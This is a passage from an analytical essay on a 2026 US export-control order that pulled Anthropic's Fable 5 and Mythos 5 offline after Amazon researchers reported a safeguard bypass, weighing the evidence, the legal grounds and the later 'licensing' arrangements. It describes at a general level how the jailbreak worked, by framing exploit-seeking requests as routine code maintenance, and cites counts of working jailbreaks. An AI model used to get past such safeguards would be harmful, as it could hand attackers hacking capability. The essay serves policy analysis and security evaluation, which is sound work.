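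Officials described something much more serious. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached portions of Mythos that posed a national security threat, and eWeek described the bypass as unmasking the model's underlying cyber capabilities. The NSA's reported conclusion is the best support for this account, but it is ambiguous. If the agency found that the bypass removed the cybersecurity safeguards altogether, then Amazon had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic and Moussouris were badly wrong. If it only found that Fable 5 did what Amazon reported, it confirmed something nobody disputes. The government has not published the NSA's check. A US official told Axios in July that the government had run its own tests, but did not describe the results.

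The public evidence favours the milder reading. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's summary of the government's view, but misrepresenting CAISI on the day the controls ended would have been a large risk for the company. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that he had not seen anyone claim that Moussouris was lying or mistaken. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what risk his department had seen in leaving the models online, according to Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

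Secret evidence could still change this account. Nolan, summarising Semafor's reporting, wrote that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass. If true, that would be a strong reason to act quickly. But Albergotti's article for Semafor does not connect the suspected Chinese access with the bypass.

The officials' best argument is that a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards was more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model's. The model behind those safeguards was more dangerous than the one behind any other public product, and an attacker who found the gap could try to widen it, as the AI Security Institute had been doing with its own method. This argument does not depend on Amazon's examples. It is a reasonable argument for investigating urgently and perhaps for a short suspension, but a weak one for an open-ended withdrawal, because on 12 June nobody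 had publicly shown that the gap could be widened enough to make Fable 5 do anything that GPT-5.5 could not already do.

### How security specialists responded

On Sunday 14 June Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and a group of colleagues sent Lutnick and Cairncross an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions and commit to an open, scientific process for judging AI risks. Reuters reported that more than 80 security executives and experts had signed by Monday, and SC Media later counted over 100. The signatories included Paul Vixie, a prominent computer scientist, and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

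The signatories argued that the bypass allowed only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's older models could do the same. They also thought the order hurt defenders most, because attackers can use a Chinese model beyond the reach of American export controls, while companies that follow the law lose the best available tool for repairing their software.

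Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their signatures add little to her account of the bypass. The signatures are better evidence about what defenders need, which the signatories know from their daily work.

The letter also overstates its case by claiming that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model, and Epoch AI's figures for its predecessor showed a real lead in building exploits. The signatories did not need this claim, because their case holds if the bypass did not unlock any ability that sets the model apart from others.

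Stamos made that narrower argument to Axios. He said that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He also said that a user could not give Fable 5 the whole core of the Linux operating system and ask for every security bug, and Amazon did not claim otherwise. This difference holds only if the safeguards block the more harmful requests, and Moussouris's description of the paper does not suggest that they failed to.

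The administration did not publish a technical reply. Axios reported that officials regarded the expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat", and Kahn identified her as Moussouris. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic did choose her, and she had firm views about export controls after helping to renegotiate an international agreement on them. But officials had Amazon's paper and could have pointed out any mistake in her description of it.

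Moussouris was probably wrong to write that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, a drawback she had predicted.

### Whether the same standard would halt every release

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that if the government applied its standard across the industry, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is true if the standard is that any bypass justifies a recall. 0DIN (2026), which sells a tool for testing models against known attacks, found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The shutdown interrupted its tests of Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum, and the counts do not show how harmful each jailbreak was. Still, if the government were recalling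 models for having any jailbreak, it would have started with the older ones. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had recently used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine completely with ransomware.

But officials described a narrower standard. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Companies could therefore keep releasing weaker models, even ones that could be jailbroken. Anthropic's warning was more accurate for frontier models. If officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, no company could release a model at the Mythos level. Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise say that officials did ask for such safeguards in the first days after the order.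 Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold by early July.

Sacks and the source who criticised Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" implied a more lenient standard, under which a company may release a powerful model if it agrees to fix or suspend the model when someone reports a serious bypass. This standard would not halt releases, and Anthropic's plan for Fable 5 assumed that the company would respond in much this way. On 12 June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about who decides whether a bypass is serious. Under the government's version of the standard, a developer would have to accept officials' judgement within hours, without seeing the analysis behind it.

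## Whether export control law allowed the order

Lutnick could overrule Anthropic's view of the bypass only if export control law gave him that power. The law probably lets the Commerce Department control who receives a copy of an AI model. The order of 12 June went further and controlled who could use a model. By December 2026 there was no reported court decision on whether that was lawful.

Legal commentary became harsher after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. On 15 June, Rozenshtein (2026) had called the government's authority "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, though he thought the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was legally dubious. On 17 June, Phillips-Robins (2026) argued in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* that there was no export for the letter to restrict.

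### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US law on exports of civilian products that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover items, which can be physical goods, software or technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item.

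An exporter needs a licence, or permission for a particular transaction, if the item, destination, recipient or intended use is sensitive enough. Suppose a firm in Ohio makes a controlled machine tool. Shipping it to Toronto is an export, and sending it on from there to a third country is a re-export. Passing it from one Toronto company to another is an in-country transfer. Showing the tool's confidential design to a visiting Canadian engineer in Boston is a deemed export to Canada.

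BIS publishes most of its licence requirements, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and that public restrictions often follow. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters in 2025. A chip company that gets one can usually keep selling to its other customers.

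The letter to Anthropic named two products but no customers. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company had to apply for a licence before any export, re-export, transfer or deemed export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic was to apply through BIS's online portal and that the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter.

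"Foreign person" is narrower than "foreign national", the term Anthropic used when describing the order. It excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States, so a Canadian with a green card could legally have kept using Fable 5. This made no practical difference, because Anthropic could not check immigration status any better than citizenship.

### The power over emerging technologies

Lutnick's first legal ground was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a provision of ECRA that requires the Commerce Secretary to set appropriate controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The text on FindLaw allows interim controls, such as notifying someone that an export now needs a licence. Lutnick sent almost exactly that kind of notice, and a three-day-old frontier model is a natural example of an emerging technology.

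But this power applies only to technology the government has "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. That subsection requires several agencies to identify the technology together, allow a period for public comment, and consider how well export controls would limit the technology's spread abroad. Anthropic could have used the comment period to point out that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws as Fable 5.

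Commerce could not have completed that process for these two models in the three days after their release. It could argue that it had already identified some broader category that includes them, or that Congress would not have wanted officials to collect comments before an emergency measure, since an interim control would then come too late to be useful. The second argument makes practical sense but is hard to reconcile with the statute's wording, which permits interim controls on technology that has already been through the process.

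### The rule on military intelligence

The other legal ground was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). It is part of a set of controls that BIS created in 2021, in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, to keep American items away from the military intelligence services of certain countries.

*Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, has two relevant paragraphs. Paragraph (a) applies to exporters who know that an item is intended for military intelligence use in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. Paragraph (b), which Lutnick cited, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of such use, or of someone diverting the item to it. Mowshowitz doubted that the regulation applied to Anthropic because nobody intended the models for those countries. That would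 be a good objection under paragraph (a), but paragraph (b) requires only that BIS see an unacceptable risk.

This is therefore the stronger of the two grounds. It covers any item subject to the export regulations, so Commerce did not first have to identify the models as an emerging technology. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

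But neither Canada nor Britain is on the list, and the order applied to Canadians and Britons too. The government's best answer is that diversion can start anywhere. Someone could open an account in Toronto and pass a model's answers to Chinese intelligence, so a control limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade. That risk would justify watching for suspicious accounts, and perhaps requiring licences for some countries or types of customer. But officials could justify requiring a licence for every foreign person only if they thought no foreign user was safe enough, and that would turn a rule about particular countries into a rule about all of them. Nationality is also a poor guide to this risk, because an American can pass on an answer as easily as a Canadian.

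Officials did not make exceptions for allies. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exception for British people and companies, but an administration official called the idea "completely illogical", in a report that Mowshowitz quotes. Refusing makes sense if the aim was to keep the models offline until Anthropic had fixed them, but it is harder to explain as a way of stopping Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown described the use of these grounds for a worldwide requirement as "without precedent".

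The letter also gave no standard for deciding when a risk is unacceptable. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two possible standards. A government could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models do not, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if other models have the same capability. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results is a strong defence under the first standard and nearly irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for both, but expects agencies to drift towards the second because it is easier to apply. The second standard would also cover far more models, since almost every frontier model can do something that officials could call sensitive.

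### Two Canadians and a prompt

Both legal grounds apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers, so neither supports the order unless using a model counts as one of these. Suppose two Canadian citizens, one at home in Toronto and the other on a work visa in Boston, each ask Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The model runs on servers in the United States and returns a page of text to each of them.

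An ordinary export means sending or taking an item out of the country. In the Toronto example, the model's weights stayed on the server and only a summary of a contract crossed the border. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, the industry has relied widely on these opinions, and they were still on the BIS website after the order. BIS can change its position, but companies that have built their businesses on the published one would reasonably expect it to announce the change before threatening anyone with prosecution.

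Nothing crossed the border when the Canadian user in Boston used Fable 5, so the government needs the rule on deemed exports, which covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a prompt does not release either one. BIS explained in 2016 that the technology has to be revealed to the person, so briefly seeing an item or merely having potential access to it is not necessarily a release. The user in Boston does not see Fable 5's weights, design or source code. If there was no release, Commerce had no authority over that user's access.

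The rules on ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs and people can hardly read. Giving source code to a foreign person in the United States can be a deemed export, but the regulations exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. Someone who buys a program on a disc has its object code, but a Fable 5 user does not have even that. The comparison is stronger for the Canadian in Boston than for the one in Toronto, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports.

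The answer changes if the person receives the model itself.

| Canadian citizen | What the person receives | Likely result on BIS's earlier approach |
|---|---|---|
| User in Toronto | Fable 5's answer | No export of the model |
| User in Boston on a work visa | Fable 5's answer | No release, so no deemed export |
| User in Boston with permanent residence | Fable 5's answer | Not a "foreign person", so the deemed export rule does not apply |
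| Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, with access to the weights | The model itself | Probably a deemed export |
| Researcher in Toronto to whom Anthropic sends the weights | The model itself | Probably an export |

The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for some of Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights could also have denied access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

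The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. Their inference is reasonable but not decisive, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The advisory opinions are better evidence because in them BIS interpreted its own rules.

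### Whether the model is a controlled item

Commerce also had to show that the models were items it could control. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would rescind it, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". In June 2026 the administration used a private letter to impose a control that went further in one respect, because the earlier rule covered model weights but not use of the models.

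Mayer Brown thinks the order may be the first to treat a model itself, apart from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Controlled technology has to be information needed for some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might also have used an exception for software that is already widely available to the public. This is hard to combine with the argument about prompts, because Anthropic would have to say that it had distributed the model widely, while its best argument about the two Canadians is that it had never given the model to any user. Lawyers may argue both in the alternative, but the argument that no user received the model is much stronger because its weights are secret.

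### The government's best replies

The government could argue that letting someone use a model counts as releasing its technology, because a competitor can copy the model by training on its answers, which is called distillation. The competitor has then in a sense extracted the technology without seeing the weights. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dispute, because it has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek distill its models.

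However, distillation takes a very large number of questions, and the two Canadians asked one each. The risk of distillation would support limits on bulk use, or on customers with links to rival developers, much better than a ban on every foreign user. Also, under the object code rule, handing over object code does not count as a release merely because someone could laboriously reverse engineer it, so answering a question should hardly count as a release merely because someone could use the answers for distillation.

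A more promising argument treats the model's answers as the export. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that some outputs are technology, because they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This argument fits the ordinary meaning of "release", since the user receives the answer. If the Canadian in Toronto had asked for a working attack on a power company's software and Fable 5 had written one, the government would have a serious case that something controlled had left the country.

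But a summary of a contract is not technology in this sense, so the theory covers only some of a model's answers. Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that the classifiers were not good enough. The legal question then depends again on the disputed evidence about Amazon's bypass. The theory fits Mythos 5 better, because fewer safeguards kept its approved users from getting a working exploit. The letter did not rely on the theory for either model. Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

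The last reply is that the government had to act quickly. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which gives an export lawyer's view of the dispute, sets out the case for stopping a possible deemed export first and settling the technical argument afterwards. Hoefer similarly argues that nobody can "un-export" a capability after it has spread. If officials honestly feared that foreign intelligence services could reach Mythos-level hacking tools through a gap in the safeguards, waiting months for public comments would have made no sense.

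Urgency is a good reason for acting by letter and before the evidence was complete. It does not resolve the case of the two Canadians, because using a service does not become an export in an emergency if it isn't one under the law. Urgency also becomes a weaker excuse each week a temporary measure lasts.

The government had no obviously better law to use. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers the Treasury's sanctions powers, which come from a different statute and already restrict some cloud services for Russia. But that statute forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a control in a temporary category of its list, with technical thresholds for all developers. That would be fairer than a letter to one company, but BIS would still have to show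 that using a model is an export.

### What Congress asked and what Kessler answered

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked him to list every legal authority he relied on. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. Other questions asked what facts supported the military intelligence finding, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested all of them against the same standard. They wanted a reply by 26 June.

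In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help to review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal agreement before it sends an "is informed" letter.

Kessler's answer reasonably describes how these letters usually work, and it fits the military intelligence rule. It fits the emerging technology provision much less well, because under that provision several agencies must identify a technology before Commerce can control it. Unless they had already done so, his answer suggests that one of the letter's two legal grounds was missing a required step.

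Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about the report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

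His denial is compatible with the other accounts if Jassy's call prompted the evaluation and the evaluation then prompted the letter. That would have left officials little time, because the letter arrived on 12 June. Herrera and Nolan date Jassy's call with Bessent to 11 June, and a WIRED report that Mowshowitz quotes puts it on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers thought that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. They could still have considered the remaining risk too high for a model this capable, but Kessler did not describe what they had found before the letter went out.

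Members of both parties were uneasy about governing by private letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly came as letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

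The main legal question was still open on 3 August, when five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick and other officials (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026). They asked whether the administration would use export controls again to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States, and how that would be consistent with existing law. They also asked what notice and chance to appeal a company would get. They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, but wanted Congress to write the rules for such cases.

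### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. Mowshowitz thought the company would probably have won if a judge had considered the merits, but he expected the government to argue that ECRA barred courts from hearing the case. He also thought that suing would have made a political settlement much less likely. Anthropic's best product was offline, so a negotiated return within weeks was worth more to it than a legal victory much later.

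A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead, filing its complaint in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the suspension. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to request a temporary block in the meantime.

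Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials, which the sanctions statute protects. Legion's Canadian developers were in the same position as the user in Toronto, so its complaint directly raised the question about remote access. The complaint was less suited to testing the rule on deemed exports, which would need a plaintiff like the user in Boston.

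The case became less urgent within a week, when Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Courts do not usually rule on an order that no longer applies unless the plaintiff can show that the same thing is likely to happen again. Kessler gave Legion some support on that point at the July hearing, when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". No ruling or dismissal had been reported by early December. Any appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit, where two of the three judges on the Pentagon case had accepted the government's fears about what Anthropic might do.

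## How access was restored and what was then asked of other developers

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the officials who had shut them down. The talks ended after 18 days, when Lutnick sent a letter that dropped the licence requirement but kept the right to bring it back. Before the talks ended, the government had also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, and OpenAI agreed without being ordered to.

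### The talks in Washington

By the middle of June Anthropic had technical staff in Washington, but the two sides were stuck. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and Anthropic had said since the launch that this was probably impossible for any AI model. They also got on badly. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had done a poor job of appreciating the ideological differences between them, and that "it's like they just speak different languages", in a remark quoted by Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

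Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, reportedly took over from Amodei as lead negotiator. Lutnick addressed his final letter to Brown. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), took this as a sign that the two sides had worked around the friction with Amodei without resolving it. A new negotiator may well have helped, but Anthropic was also building the classifier officials wanted, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

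The government restored access to Mythos 5 first. On the afternoon of 26 June, it sent Anthropic a letter allowing the company to supply the model to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public model, Fable 5, but officials knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

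Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and developer platform the next day. Subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits. Mythos 5's foreign partners had to wait longer. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access among its domestic and international partners, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them. So officials still had the informal say over the partner list that they had gained in the spring.

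### What Anthropic gave

Anthropic's most visible concession was the new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company said that in the remaining cases the model might reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as before. Amazon's researchers had presented their requests as ordinary maintenance, so the classifier will also block some programmers' real maintenance work. Alex Stamos, who had organised the security specialists' open letter, complained that American models would become less useful for defence outside a trusted group. He argued that a security company in that group still could not build a product for its own customers on a restricted model, and might turn to a Chinese one.

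According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers thought highly of both the old and the new safeguards. If that is true of the old ones, the new classifier probably did more to end the dispute than to make Fable 5 safer. It fixed the specific problem officials had complained about, so they could lift the order without conceding that they had overreacted. It still fell far short of the unbreakable safeguards they had reportedly asked for, because it dealt with only one technique and Anthropic expected people to find others.

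The company also made four broader commitments:

- For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help test them.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, let them test the repairs, and send them its threat reports before publication.
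- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide a significant amount of computing power for it.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it presented the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

Lutnick's letter described the deal in vaguer terms. According to Spencer Fane, it lists commitments to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter set no criteria for doing so, which left the government largely free to interpret the terms itself. Anthropic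 had asked on 12 June for a transparent and fair process, but the letter gave it no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and had no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. Spencer Fane compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate ordinary software flaws.

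The draft has five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria, starting with capability gain. If capability gain scores zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise it, for instance if the developer cannot fix the problem soon, but may not lower it.

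Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's description of Amazon's paper give enough information for a rough assessment of the finding that led to the order.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | Zero on Anthropic's tests, because weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration |
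| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, because it exposed several flaws, though it produced exploit code for only one |
| Ease of weaponisation | A user needs little skill with AI models to turn the technique into an attack | Uncertain: the prompts were simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps to get test scripts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Low if only Amazon knew it; high if many people would think of asking for routine maintenance |

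On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass rates CJS-0 because it scores zero for capability gain, even though it might have scored quite high on some of the other three rows. Anthropic and the government could therefore accept the whole scale and still disagree about the bypass. An official worried about harder targets would not score the capability gain at zero without further tests.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes for the example that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero today.

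This is a sensible way for a company to decide which reports to deal with first, but it is less suitable for deciding what the public should tolerate, because the baseline depends on what other developers release. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, similar jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less severe on this scale, even though the world has become more dangerous. The scale therefore incorporates one of the two legal standards Hoefer described, the one that compares a model with its available rivals, and that standard favours Anthropic in this dispute.

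Anthropic published the scale together with a list of what its classifiers should block on Fable 5, which includes exploit development as a high-risk activity. Amazon's one demonstration of an exploit arguably belongs in that category, but it scores zero for severity because other models could write the same exploit. Both judgements can be right, since a safeguard can fail without leading to much harm.

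### What the June executive order asks of developers

Administration officials had accused Anthropic of failing to honour President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a scheme for the most capable models, and the scheme did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5.

The agencies had to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination for each model, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

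- ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Trump had declined to sign a draft in May that allowed up to 90 days. Some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The signed version also gave the Commerce Secretary a consulting role. David Sacks, by then the former AI czar, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. That may be too optimistic. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, points out that the 30 days come before partners get the model, and the public normally gets it after they do. A developer could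 avoid some of the delay by handing over the model while still running its own tests.

The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not conflict in law with the letter that Lutnick sent ten days later, though critics have often compared the two and the contrast is embarrassing for the administration. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves any power that an agency already has under a statute. Lutnick relied on export control law, so the legality of his letter does not depend on the order Trump signed on 2 June.

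### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day the government cleared Mythos 5 for US institutions, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned to open them to everyone but gave them only to a small group of partners. Altman called the change "bad news" and said that the government had requested it. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* gives the reported reason as concern about cyber capabilities, as with Fable 5. OpenAI said that only Sol, the largest of the three models, advanced the frontier.

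Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which may just mean that it chose them itself and sent over a list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the federal government, and PYMNTS describes them as approved by the administration.

Axios reported that the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited release began. OpenAI had complied but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

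OpenAI suffered much less from this than Anthropic had. No customer had built anything on GPT-5.6, so nobody's product stopped working overnight, and no Commerce Department order took a tool away from OpenAI's foreign staff. Asking before a launch is better than ordering a recall three days after it, but a request leaves less of a record. Legion, an Anthropic customer, could sue over Lutnick's letter, while a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge.

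### Whether this amounts to licensing

People began calling these arrangements a licensing system before there was any order. When the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to more organisations, Dean Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" (quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*). Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and helped draft its AI Action Plan. When Trump signed the executive order, Ball predicted that its voluntary scheme would be compulsory in practice. On 26 June, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right.

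Ball's main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including, he thought, the officials in charge. He also argued that delay is unusually expensive for AI companies because they earn most of their profit from a model in the few months before competitors catch up, and each week of waiting shortens that period. Investors, he added, are paying for data centres on the assumption that the companies can sell to the whole world, not to a hundred approved customers. Willison (2026) quoted this passage the same day. Ball announced that month that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he had, or was about to have, an interest of his own. However, he made his prediction about the executive order before OpenAI's model was held up, and he had used the word "licensing" weeks earlier.

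Adam Conner reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps amount to one. He says the government decides the standard, who gets a model early and when the public may have it, and companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same, but he objects to officials holding such a power in secret. They could, for example, approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He gives no evidence that anyone has tried this, but published rules would make it easier to detect.

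The administration responds that the scheme is voluntary and that the order rules out licensing. Sacks added that officials would review only models with a real jump in cyber capabilities, and that he did not believe Trump would let the scheme turn into a licensing agency. But on 30 June Lutnick announced on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which made the administration's position harder to defend.

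Just Security argued in June that the executive order could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. That is probably right about an open attempt, but courts act only when somebody sues, and neither company did. Anthropic wanted its model back within weeks, and OpenAI had received only a request. The government is also a large customer for many AI developers, as Fenwick notes, which gives them another reason not to refuse.

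Under a licensing system, a company normally needs permission before it acts, can find out what it must do to get permission, and faces a penalty if it goes ahead without it. OpenAI waited for permission in June and July. The order against Anthropic showed what the penalty could be, although Lutnick had imposed it over a reported jailbreak and Anthropic says it had approval to launch. But the government had published no requirements for getting permission. On 13 June, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, told Politico that the government had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" because it had dismissed the risks earlier and never hired the experts it now needed.

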